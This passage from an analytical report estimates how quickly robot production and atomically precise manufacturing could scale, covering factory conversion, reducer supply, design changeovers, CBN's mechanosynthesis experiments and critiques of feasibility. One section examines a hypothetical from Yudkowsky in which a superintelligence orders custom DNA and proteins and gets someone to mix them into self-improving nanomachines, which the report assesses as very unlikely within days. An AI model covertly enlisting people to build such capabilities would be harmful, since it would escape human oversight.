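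Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory adds six to nine months for an urgent project in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing plant can be quicker. Ford took eight to ten months to convert one in Louisville to make electric vehicles.

One estimate is that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. It is based on a production target set by the robot maker Agility, reduced by 40% to be cautious. Agility's plant has so far made at most 500 robots a year, a twelfth of the reduced target. At that output per square foot, making 10 million a year would take at least 240 factories the size of Tesla's.

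Precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, would run short before other parts. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. The study's humanoid design needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other product used any. Cycloidal reducers set the same limit, since the world makes 2 million a year and each robot needs four. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach this limit about two and a half years after 2025.

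Denain and Rivière think strong demand could also raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. They think that if demand for humanoids surged at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. These estimates assume that people run the expansion without help from the new robots.

### Could car factories make a billion robots?

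Much higher estimates come from imagining that carmakers switch to robots. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from the 90 million cars the world makes each year, at about 1,500 kg each. If converted factories made half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would make:

90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it might take less than five years. Without car factories, going from 10,000 a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. Todd guesses that help from a superintelligence could make this expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones.

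Kokotajlo responded with a faster estimate. He guessed that output could grow tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years, if people treated humanoids as the key to winning a world war. Todd replied that even wartime production had not grown that fast for that long.

With a superintelligence in charge, Kokotajlo expected production to reach a billion robots a year within about one year. He imagined it studying decades of data from companies such as Tesla and Boston Dynamics, then planning in a week how to convert existing factories. Carrying out the plan would take six months and bring production to about a million robots a year. He assumed that governments would waive most rules. He also argued that ordinary delays can't be as fixed as they look, because SpaceX already seems to work about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin.

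| Estimate | Humanoids a year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, plausible case | 5–10 million | 3 years from a surge in demand |
| Todd | About 1 billion | Perhaps under 5 years |
| Kokotajlo, people in charge | 1 billion | 5 years |
| Kokotajlo, superintelligence in charge | 1 billion | About 1 year |

Weight is a poor guide to what a car factory can make. Making a billion humanoids a year would require 2,000 times the current output of planetary reducers, or 11 doublings. Output would have to double every five and a half months to reach that level in five years, or every 33 days to reach it in one. Simpler designs with fewer precision gears would help.

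Wartime conversions also reused less of the old equipment than the word "conversion" suggests. When Ford began making aircraft engines at its Rouge plant, it already had only a tenth of the tools it needed. For Kokotajlo's estimate to hold, a superintelligence would therefore have to get new tools and reducer factories built, not just planned, much faster than any have been so far.

Timothy B. Lee is far more sceptical. In Cotra and Lee, his discussion with Cotra, he expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a robot that matches human abilities and 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired ones. His main example is Starship, whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread widely six years earlier but still hadn't. He suspects this was partly because of low profits, which would be much less of a problem for robots that could replace most workers.

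### Which delays could AI shorten?

AI would help most where people now spend time working out what to do, and least where materials or machines need time.

| Cause of delay | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Trace a failure through sensor data | Collecting enough failures |
| Training | Copy a skill to every robot | Learning it the first time |
| Setting up machines | Calculate good starting settings | Making and measuring trial parts |
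| Queues for machine tools | Schedule jobs better | Waiting while machines are nearly always busy |
| Curing and heat treatment | Choose faster materials | Chemical reactions and heating |
| Defects that appear slowly | Recognise early signs | Months of use |

Fault diagnosis is already getting faster. Figure says its diagnostic software can find the cause of a robot's problem in minutes. Some knowledge will be harder to acquire because it exists only in the heads of experienced workers. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on such work because it is profitable, and that very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

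Bohn and Lapré report in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* that new chip processes sometimes start with yields well below 50%. An experiment usually takes more than a month, even when its chips go to the front of every queue. As with prototypes, instant planning and analysis would not shorten the time the chips spend in the factory.

AI could also choose better experiments and run more of them at once. Bohn and Lapré describe a chip company where some products needed over 20 times as much production as others to gain the same ten points of yield. They attribute the difference partly to better systems for experimenting and lessons from other products. So good methods can shorten a ramp a lot, even if each experiment takes just as long.

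Queues get much worse as machines get busier. If jobs arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula gives the average wait as:

wait = average job time × u / (1 − u)

When a machine is busy 80% of the time, a job waits for four times the average job time, and at 95% it waits for 19 times. Better scheduling would reduce these waits by making arrivals less random. But an industry trying to grow as fast as possible would want to keep its machines busy, so it would have little spare capacity for urgent trial parts.

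Curing and heat treatment are less of a problem for the rate of production. If glue takes a day to cure, a factory can cure a thousand parts at once. This takes more space, and each part takes longer to finish, but output per day can be just as high. The delay matters more when engineers must see the finished part before they can try the next change.

### When should a factory stop changing its design?

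Each new model requires repeating part of the production ramp-up. When American shipyards switched from Liberty ships to the newer Victory ships, some had to lay off workers temporarily while they rebuilt their berths. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* also notes that the shipyards lost some of the savings from building the same ship repeatedly.

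*Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* found in a laboratory experiment that people carried some of what they learned in one production ramp-up over to the next.

Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, model the choice between mastering a process and improving it. In simplified form:

knowledge = starting knowledge + a × learning effort − b × process change

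Knowledge here means how well the factory can carry out its current process, and more knowledge raises the yield. Changing the process lowers the cost of each unit but makes some of that knowledge obsolete. The number a measures how easy the process is to learn, and b measures how much a change disrupts it.

They find that a factory should sometimes avoid all changes at first, even if changes cost nothing. This is best when the factory starts with little knowledge, learning is difficult, small changes are very disruptive, products have short lives, or demand grows steeply. Most of these conditions would probably apply during an industrial explosion, although AI could make learning easier.

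The chipmaker Intel has worked this way since about 1991. Its new plants use the same equipment and settings as the plant that developed the process, even when better equipment is on sale. Terwiesch and Xu show that yields kept rising after one such transfer but had dropped in an earlier generation, which Intel did not copy exactly. However, most of Intel's competitors allowed more changes, and Intel's foundation helped fund the study.

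A simple calculation shows how often to redesign a product. Suppose engineers could raise a factory's output by r each month, but each changeover costs c months of output. If the factory changes over every T months, it loses c/T of its output to changeovers. It also runs about rT/2 behind the latest design on average. The total loss is smallest when:

T = √(2c / r)

If designs improve by 3% a month and a changeover costs three weeks of output, the factory should keep each design for about seven months. If AI made designs improve four times as fast, the factory should change them every three and a half months, but it would then lose about a fifth of its output to changeovers. AI would also have to make changeovers quicker to avoid that loss.

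Wartime aircraft makers tried to avoid the choice by keeping the assembly line unchanged and modifying finished aircraft elsewhere. This was very inefficient. In one case, workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

A growing industry could instead leave its existing factories alone and use new designs only in new ones, which would soon outnumber the old. But a factory with a new design would probably take longer to reach full output than an exact copy of an old one. If every generation of factories had a new design, each design would have to raise output per unit of capital by a factor of at least:

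2^(extra delay / doubling time)

A one-month delay is worth accepting for a 12% improvement if the doubling time is six months, but the improvement would have to be 41% if the doubling time is two months.

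## What is atomically precise manufacturing, and how fast could it be?

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would control where individual atoms or molecules go. Its advocates expect desktop factories that could make a kilogram of products an hour. So far, the closest experiments have added 18 carbon atoms to a silicon surface in a chosen pattern. Even if APM worked as well as its advocates hope, industry would probably still take days or weeks to double, because it would need time to collect the energy for each doubling.

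### Drexler's proposal

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that machines could hold molecules in exact positions and make them react there, according to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. In this process, called mechanosynthesis, a tool brings molecules together at a chosen site, whereas in ordinary chemistry they drift through a liquid or gas and react wherever they meet. Mechanosynthesis could in principle build a gear or a motor a few atoms at a time.

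Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes a robot arm for this job, 100 nanometres long and 30 wide. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) Freitas and Merkle count 49 parts in the arm and estimate that it and its supports would contain about ten million atoms. The arm would have to be very stiff, because heat makes atoms vibrate, and a flexible arm could attach its molecule in the wrong place.

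One arm could never make anything large. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5×10²⁵ atoms, so a tool that placed one atom a second would need 1.6×10¹⁸ years, or about 100 million times the age of the universe. Drexler expected tools to work much faster than this. Freitas and Merkle quote an early comparison with enzymes, the fastest of which process almost a million molecules a second. At a million placements a second, the number of tools needed to make a kilogram an hour is:

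5×10²⁵ atoms / (3,600 seconds × 1,000,000 placements a second) ≈ 1.4×10¹⁶

If each of these tools were one of Drexler's arms, they would weigh just over 2 grams in total. A real factory would weigh far more, because it would also need power, cooling and machines to put the parts together.

The arms could not all work on the same object, because only about 3×10¹⁴ of them, a fiftieth of the number needed, would fit around a cube 20 cm wide. Drexler's solution is convergent assembly, in which tools build many tiny blocks at once, slightly larger machines join these into bigger blocks, and so on until the product is finished.

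If each stage joined eight cubes into one cube twice as wide, going from 1 nanometre to 20 cm would take about 28 stages. Because smaller machines work faster, each stage would take half as long as the next, so all the earlier stages together would take no longer than the last one. Drexler's design has ten stages, and Freitas and Merkle note that the machines in nearly all of them are about as large as the parts they handle.

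Freitas and Merkle describe a complete factory that would take in small organic molecules dissolved in a liquid, sort and orient them, and produce a 1 kg object about 20 cm across in roughly an hour. Most of the early work would happen in molecular mills, where conveyors carry parts past a row of fixed tools that each do one job.

Mills could be faster than arms because they are specialised. J. Storrs Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, gives a deliberately extreme estimate for a mill that makes parts of 10,000 atoms each. The mill would consist of a million parts and make a billion parts a second, so in a millisecond it would make as many parts as it contains. But those parts would all be the same, and Hall supposes that a self-replicating system might need 100 kinds. It would therefore need many different mills, as well as machines to assemble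 the parts.

### Factories instead of replicators

Drexler's early designs were microscopic machines that would each copy themselves. According to Freitas and Merkle, a tape of building instructions fills most of the interior in one design. The machine also carries its own computer and power supply. In a factory, a huge number of tools could share the instructions, computer and power supply.

By 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix were emphasising the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic replicators. Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) had already described a factory made of many small fabricators. It could build a copy of itself, and would have spare fabricators and computers so that it could keep working after radiation damaged some of them. Drexler's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013) also describes factory-style systems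 that build progressively larger components.

### Errors and heat

Drexler calculated that a stiff arm might make only one mistake in 10¹⁵ operations. At that rate, a kilogram of diamond would contain about 50 billion mistakes, but only one in 100 million newly built arms would contain any.

A simpler machine could tolerate a higher error rate. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's "minimal assembler", which has about 20 million atoms and could work with one mistake in 100 million operations. If each operation placed one atom, about 18% of its copies would contain a mistake. Even if every mistake stopped a copy from working, the other 82% could keep copying themselves.

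Each reaction also releases heat. Pulling a hydrogen atom off silicon with a carbon-tipped molecule releases about 2 electronvolts, according to *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). If placing each carbon atom released the same amount, making a kilogram of diamond would release 16 megajoules. At a kilogram an hour, that is 4.5 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles use. A desktop factory could probably get rid of this much heat, but it would need a cooling system.

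### Possible routes to APM

The most direct route is to place atoms with a scanning probe, a microscope that can position a sharp tip to within less than the width of an atom. This already works on a very small scale, but one probe is far too slow for manufacturing. Researchers would have to use it to build smaller tools, which would then build many more tools.

Another route starts with larger building blocks. Ordinary chemistry can make trillions of identical molecules at once, and a machine would only have to put them in the right places. If each block contained 10,000 atoms, building a kilogram would take 10,000 times fewer placements than placing single atoms. Drexler (2015) proposes this approach in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* and calls it molecular additive manufacturing. The first design in Foresight Institute's *Molecular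 Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) is also a molecular printer that assembles such blocks.

Proteins and DNA could provide the blocks or even the first positioning machines. A protein is a chain that folds into an exact shape, and DNA strands pair up so predictably that researchers can design them to form sheets and boxes. AI is already good at part of this design work, as Anthropic's protein designs show. But biological molecules are relatively weak and stable only in a limited range of temperatures, so machines made from them would probably have to build stiffer machines before anyone could make engines or machine tools this way.

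Engineers could also keep shrinking conventional machines, as Richard Feynman suggested in 1959. The company Atomic Machines makes tiny devices from digital designs, though without atomic precision. It has raised $250 million and presented a switch that works in 50 microseconds (Popa, 2026, *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*). A chart in the company's *The Matter Compiler* still lists motors, gears and grippers as future possibilities, and a self-copying factory would need all three.

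### What experiments had achieved by late 2026

CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa has come closest to Drexler's original idea. The Canadian Bank Note Company created it by buying Nanofactory Corporation in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main papers, and the commentary *Mechanosynthesis* connects the experiments to more than two decades of their theoretical work.

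An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and senses individual atoms through a tiny electric current. CBN reversed the arrangement. Its moving probe is a flat silicon chip, and the sharp points are single molecules standing on the surface below. Each molecule has three legs, a cage of atoms like a fragment of diamond, and a pair of carbon atoms at the top with an iodine atom as a cap. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used these molecules to put carbon on the chip:

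1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip with voltage pulses, which left two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. They removed the iodine from a molecule to expose its carbon.
3. They switched off the voltage and brought the chip towards the molecule and back, going 50 picometres closer each time (less than half the length of the carbon pair) and taking an image after each approach.
4. Once the carbon had bonded to the chip, pulling the chip away broke the carbon's bond to the molecule.

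Each molecule delivers only one pair of carbon atoms, so every placement needs a new molecule. Nine placements produced an X-shaped pattern of 18 atoms. The team also made four-atom chains by placing carbon pairs on top of earlier ones. The structures lasted for days or weeks at 4 kelvin (−269°C).

Of 351 attempts, 93% succeeded. The rate was 97% for the easiest step and 84% for the hardest. Building two four-atom chains side by side took four steps, and multiplying their success rates gives a 70% chance of completing all four without an error. In nine of the failures, the tool took a hydrogen atom from the chip instead of leaving its carbon there.

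Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on silicon without a hydrogen coating. The tool left its pair of carbon atoms on the surface only 54% of the time, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which made the tool hold the pair more tightly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, and the team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms. They also once removed a stray silicon atom, a first step towards correcting errors.

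| Method | Largest structure | Success per step | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding carbon to hydrogen-coated silicon | 18 atoms added | 84–97% | 4 kelvin |
| Adding carbon to bare silicon | A few steps | 54% | 4 kelvin |
| Removing silicon with the improved tool | About 10 atoms removed | 163 out of 163 | 4 and 77 kelvin |
| Drexler's mature system (calculated) | Products of about 1 kg | All but 1 in 10¹⁵ | Room temperature |

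Even with no failures in 163 attempts, the true failure rate could still be almost 2%. The minimal assembler requires a rate below one in 100 million, and showing that would take about 300 million attempts without a failure.

Speed is a bigger gap. Images from these microscopes often take minutes, so a placement probably takes at least that long. If each pair of atoms took ten minutes, reaching a million atoms a second would mean working 300 million times as fast. Better control alone won't make a microscope move millions of times faster, though AI could take over some of the operator's work. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

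Other methods are already much faster. MIT (2026) reports that its researchers and colleagues at Oak Ridge and elsewhere moved tens of thousands of atoms in minutes, at room temperature. If that means 30,000 atoms in five minutes, the rate was 100 atoms a second. However, they were rearranging atoms inside an existing material. This could give the material new quantum properties, but it does not build a new part.

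The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* lists the experiments that Freitas and Merkle think must come first. CBN has now done several of them, though on silicon instead of diamond. It has removed hydrogen by mechanical force, placed carbon pairs and carried out repeated reactions at one site. The list also calls for a sizeable three-dimensional structure and for many tools working in parallel. The paper says mass production probably depends on no longer checking every step, and CBN still checks each one.

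According to the list, working faster or in smaller spaces would also help avoid stray molecules. In a typical high vacuum, a stray molecule would hit an exposed reactive site after about 1,000 seconds. A sealed box about 20 micrometres wide would usually contain no stray molecules.

Other laboratories need to confirm CBN's results. Everyone who worked on the silicon-removal paper is or was affiliated with the company, which has filed patents on the work and does not publish the underlying data.

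### From 1,000 seconds to several weeks

Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* gives the best-known estimate of how fast such machines could multiply. A replicator with a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. One replicator and its descendants would together weigh a ton after 18 hours.

The calculation assumes that the replicators have all the fuel and raw materials they need. That might be true for the first ton, but less than four hours later, each doubling would require thousands of tons of chemicals. World production of ethylene, the main raw material for plastics, is roughly 200 million tons a year, or about 6,000 tons every 17 minutes. Growth could not continue at this pace unless the chemical industry also doubled every 17 minutes.

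Forethought's estimate is much slower, with the shortest doubling time expected to be days or weeks, based on how quickly animals reproduce. It treats nanotechnology as the last of three stages in an industrial explosion, after AI-directed human labour and fully automated robot factories. It also considers the possibility of AI developing advanced nanotechnology before robots have multiplied much, which would make even the early doublings faster.

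Binder reaches a similar range by considering energy. Batteries made with atomic precision would still store energy in chemical bonds, and wires would still have electrical resistance. Storing solar power overnight and sending it across a country would therefore take about as much material as in Binder's other designs, and the energy supply would still take weeks to double. If APM could do all its work next to the solar panels, without transporting anything, the limit would be how thin the panels could be, and Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

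A simple calculation shows why sunlight can't support doubling every 1,000 seconds. Burning a kilogram of carbon to carbon dioxide releases about 33 megajoules, so making a kilogram of carbon parts from carbon dioxide takes at least that much energy. Binder's panels deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre. If a self-copying system makes everything from carbon, the time it needs to collect the energy for a copy is at least:

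time = weight per square metre × 33 megajoules per kilogram / 40 watts per square metre

| Weight of the whole system per square metre of panel | Time to collect the energy for a copy |
|---|---|
| 1.2 grams | 1,000 seconds |
| 100 grams | 23 hours |
| 1 kg | 10 days |
| 3 kg | 29 days |

A layer of diamond weighing 1.2 grams per square metre would be about a third of a micrometre thick. That is thinner than either of the two light-absorbing layers in Binder's panel, and the 1.2 grams would also have to include the factory. Better panels would help only a little, because even converting all the sunlight into useful energy would raise the power only fivefold.

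The estimates therefore conflict mainly because they measure different things. The 1,000 seconds is the time it takes to assemble a machine from energy-rich chemicals made elsewhere. Binder's figure includes the time it takes to collect the energy. A desktop factory falls between the two. If it weighed 10 kg and produced a kilogram an hour, it could copy itself in ten hours, but only while other plants supplied its chemicals and power.

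### What APM would add to growth

APM would probably speed up the production of complicated machines much more than the growth of the energy supply. Binder's solar power system could double in weeks without APM, but the production of robots and computer chips might not keep up. If APM factories could make robots, chips, motors, and machine tools in hours, the economy's doubling time could come much closer to that of its energy supply.

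The gain would depend on how much of industry's equipment APM could make, because the remaining capital would still limit growth. To cut the whole economy's doubling time from months to weeks, APM would also have to replace most of the steelworks, mines and buildings, or make them much quicker to build.

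## How strong are the doubts about atomically precise manufacturing?

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is probably physically possible, contrary to what some critics think, because experiments have already done part of what they ruled out. A much stronger objection is that APM would take a long time to develop, even if a superintelligence did the research. Critics who doubt that APM would outperform ordinary factories are probably right about steel beams, but less likely to be right about computer chips and motors.

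### Are the tools too thick and too sticky?

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, made the best-known case that APM is impossible. In 2001 he argued that a machine would need tiny fingers to control every atom taking part in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, there wouldn't be room for enough fingers, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

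In the letters that Baum (2003) introduces in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler replied to Smalley that his designs had no fingers for holding individual atoms. A tool would carry a molecule whose atoms already hold each other in place, so it would only have to bring the molecule to the right spot. Enzymes and ribosomes, which make a cell's molecules, also work without fingers.

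Smalley then shifted to a better argument, that enzymes need water and nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that other atoms attached near the reaction site could replace water and enzymes, and that designers could avoid reactions that gave the wrong product. In the closing letter, Smalley replied that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction unless something like an enzyme guided them. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

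CBN Nano Technologies' experiments have settled part of this dispute. The team used no fingers, enzymes or water, and most of its attempts on hydrogen-coated silicon put carbon in the intended place. But Smalley was right that sticking is a problem. On bare silicon, the same tool often failed to release its carbon. Cowie and colleagues conclude that preparing the surface matters as much as choosing the tool.

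The list of reliable reactions is still short, and nobody knows how much longer it will get.

### Would heat and friction defeat stiff machines?

The physicist Richard Jones accepts that APM breaks no known physical law. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he finds no obvious errors in Drexler's book, but says that many vital components are still "black boxes". His main objection is that heat would constantly shake molecular machines and their surfaces would attract each other strongly, so they would not behave like shrunken gears and motors. He sees more promise in designs that work the way living cells do.

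How much the shaking matters depends on how stiff the machine is. The chance that heat has pushed a tool sideways by at least a distance d is:

chance = exp(−s · d² / 2E)

Here s is the tool's stiffness and E is the thermal energy, about 4.14×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Suppose an error of 0.1 nanometres, about two-thirds of the distance between bonded carbon atoms, is enough to spoil a reaction.

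| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Chance of an error | Errors at a million operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 in 13 trillion | One every five months |
| 12.5 | 1 in 3.6 million | One every 3.6 seconds |
| 1 | 30% | 300,000 a second |

A stiff enough machine could therefore tolerate the heat, but one that turned out half as stiff as planned would be millions of times less reliable.

A reply in the online discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* points out that scanning probes have positioned things with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This shows that a molecule-sized tip can hold its position when a large, rigid instrument supports it. An entirely molecule-sized machine would have no such support.

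In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) respond to a later article by Jones. They propose putting gears in sealed housings so that stray molecules can't jam them. They also expect very little friction between crystal surfaces whose atoms don't line up, an effect that experiments have confirmed.

These are good answers to the claim that stiff machines can't work, but nobody has yet built a gear or bearing by mechanosynthesis to test them. CBN's carbon experiments don't test Jones's objection either, because they ran at 4 kelvin, where thermal energy is 75 times lower than at room temperature.

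### What the reviews of 2006 and 2015 found

In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed atomically precise manufacturing for Congress. Its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly*, accepts that Drexler's arguments rest on established science, but concludes that the speed, error rate and energy efficiency such systems could reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Experiments had not yet demonstrated many of the key ideas, and making large objects would require high speed, very few errors and almost no wasted energy.

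The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and with modern studies of space elevators. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has built a space elevator.

The committee also considered the way chipmakers print circuits. If chipmakers kept halving the size of the smallest features every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions about 40 years later, in the mid-2040s. But this would produce very fine patterns on a surface, not machines with moving parts.

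In 2015 the funder Open Philanthropy, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked into APM and reported in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that there was no scientific consensus on whether it is feasible. Most of the people it interviewed thought some form of APM was possible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected it to work with only a few materials.

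Drexler's preferred route is to use machines made of soft biological molecules to build stiff ones, but Jones doubted that they could. Drexler agrees that a soft machine would shake too much to position small molecules accurately. His proposed printer would be accurate only to about a nanometre, so it would place larger building blocks that attach themselves at chosen sites. It is still unclear how such a machine would lead to one made of stiff materials.

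Drexler and Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that within a decade APM could become advanced enough to change society, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. That decade has passed without APM, but there was no such agreement or large programme either, so their forecast hasn't had a fair test.

Drexler thought disagreement about feasibility was holding the field back, while Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. CBN's progress partly supports both views. With steady funding, the company has achieved things that earlier researchers could only calculate, but nine years after its founding, its largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms.

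### Why work on diamond stalled

The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led, originally planned to build with diamond. It hoped that by 2023 it could place carbon on diamond, assemble complex structures and run many tools in parallel, and that commercial nanofactories would follow by 2030.

Almost everyone in the collaboration worked on theory. Moriarty's group was the only experimental team, and it gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few poor images.

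Much of the trouble came from the microscope's tip. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a voltage pulse. Diamond is too hard for this, so researchers working on it had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200°C routinely produces large flat areas. Researchers could not have discovered these problems by calculating how carbon bonds to diamond.

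The group then moved to silicon and used mechanical force to flip atoms back and forth. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. He considered it much harder to pick up an atom and put it down again than to slide it across a surface.

That assessment is now partly out of date. CBN's tools can release carbon reliably on a prepared surface, and adding one carbon pair to another is a small step beyond flat patterns. But CBN still works on silicon and makes one placement at a time.

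Other forecasts have also failed. *The slow road to digital matter*, from Jones's website, says the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. AI has kept much closer to Kurzweil's schedule. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a July 2026 update to *Nanotechnology* (1995), notes that even people Drexler inspired ended up using methods closer to wet chemistry than to clockwork. Shalizi doesn't think this is because they were too stupid or stubborn to see the appeal of rigid machines.

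### Could a superintelligence get there in days?

A superintelligence might skip large robots and go straight to nanotechnology. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined one ordering custom DNA and proteins from commercial laboratories and finding someone to mix them. The proteins would form a crude molecular machine that could build better machines. The process might take about a week.

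For this to happen in a week, almost everything would have to work the first time. If the plan had 20 new steps and each had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all 20 worked would be 12%. At 99% per step, it would be 82%. So the chance of success would depend a lot on how well an AI could predict reactions it had never tested.

The equations of quantum mechanics describe these reactions, but the computing needed to solve them exactly generally grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations. Doubling the number of atoms takes about eight times as much computing with a common approximation, and about 128 times as much with a more accurate one.

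Approximations are least reliable when two outcomes are almost equally likely. As CBN's tool pulls away, its carbon pair is bonded to both germanium in the tool and silicon in the surface. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.20 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.14 for the silicon bond, which would slightly favour the carbon staying on the tool, but in the experiments it usually stayed on the surface.

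A simulation of the whole movement did predict the correct result. But for the same tool on bare silicon, Blue and colleagues say the outcome is hard to predict because the difference in bond strength is small and their model has limits.

In one simulation, an earlier tool for placing carbon on diamond failed four times out of five, but in a later, more detailed simulation, it worked every time. Nobody has done the experiment that would show which simulation was right.

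Theory can also predict reactions very well. Blue and colleagues calculated that their redesigned tool would hold its carbon pair more tightly and so remove silicon more often. When they tested it, it removed silicon every time. A superintelligence could similarly choose reactions that strongly favour one outcome, instead of trying to predict those where the possible outcomes are closely matched.

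AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, showed that predicting the shapes of proteins was much easier than most people expected. But it learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had already measured. CBN's two papers give success rates for only 711 attempts with two tools, so an AI for atomically precise manufacturing would have to collect most of its own data.

Collecting the data would take time. If each attempt took ten minutes, a single microscope could show in three weeks that a reaction works 99.9% of the time, but it would take about 5,700 years to confirm the error rate of one in 100 million that Drexler's minimal assembler needs. An AI could use thousands of microscopes, or measure how errors increase with temperature and work out the rate at lower temperatures. It would still have to make and test new tools whenever its predictions were wrong.

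The protein route would probably be faster, because laboratories can make many candidates at once and AI is already good at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. But a machine that can build other machines is much harder to design than a protein that binds to a target.

Computing power could be another limit. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* (2025), an online post about substitutes for APM, argued that the first superintelligences might not have enough computing power to design nanotechnology. They would then have to build more chips, which could take years and would depend on ordinary factories.

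Reaching APM within days therefore looks very unlikely. A few years seems possible if AI could run many automated laboratories at once, but there is too little data for a good estimate.

### What could replace Drexler's design?

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that other self-copying systems would have similar effects. A gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes of data, enough to hold the plans for many machines. AI might therefore design a species that multiplied like an animal and then built power plants and chip factories.

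One commenter suggested biological robots that would multiply as fast as fruit flies and could be controlled remotely by AI. Another commenter, citing Tom Davidson, objected that this would require much more than animals have demonstrated. Millions of fly-sized bodies would have to combine without overheating, or the flies would need abilities that no fly has had.

Food would soon become a problem too. Suppose a kilogram of such creatures doubled every day and needed at least a kilogram of food for each kilogram of growth. After 33 days they would need more than 8 million tons of food a day, which is about as much grain as the world harvests per day on average. Growing more food would take a lot of land, because crops usually store less than 1% of the sunlight that reaches them. Binder's solar panels would turn about 20% of it into electricity.

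Biology may be able to make more than Smalley thought. The National Research Council describes enzymes that work at unusually high temperatures and pressures, and proteins with artificial building blocks. But no known organism makes steel or advanced computer chips. The most plausible substitute is therefore a hybrid in which organisms make chemicals and simple parts while ordinary machines do the rest. As with cheaper robots, the equipment that organisms couldn't replace would still limit growth.

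The post's last substitute is ordinary robot factories, and it cites Carl Feynman's five-week estimate for them. One commenter guessed that a machine shop would need about five years to make as much of its own contents as it could, whereas Feynman's calculation started from one year.

Robot factories could eventually replace human industry without any nanotechnology, so the post's title is right in that sense. But an industry that doubles in days is very different from one that doubles in months.

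### Would APM beat ordinary factories?

APM could work and still be a poor way to make most things. Freitas and Merkle discuss the objection that improved versions of existing methods could make everything people want. They concede that the objection has some appeal, because people know what today's products are worth but can only guess at the value of new ones. Jones adds that nanotechnology may matter most in computing, energy and medicine, where diamond's strength is less useful and other approaches could succeed sooner.

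APM's main attraction for an industrial explosion is speed. GiveWell's list of the capabilities in Drexler's *Nanosystems* includes production systems that double their capital in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. Sunlight could not supply energy fast enough for that, or for Drexler's earlier estimate of 1,000 seconds.

Steel would also be hard to beat for heavy structures. Making it from ore takes about 20 megajoules per kilogram, while making carbon parts from carbon dioxide takes at least 33. If a carbon beam weighed a fifth as much as a steel one, it would save energy only if APM used less than 100 megajoules per kilogram, about three times the minimum. Nobody knows whether APM could be that efficient.

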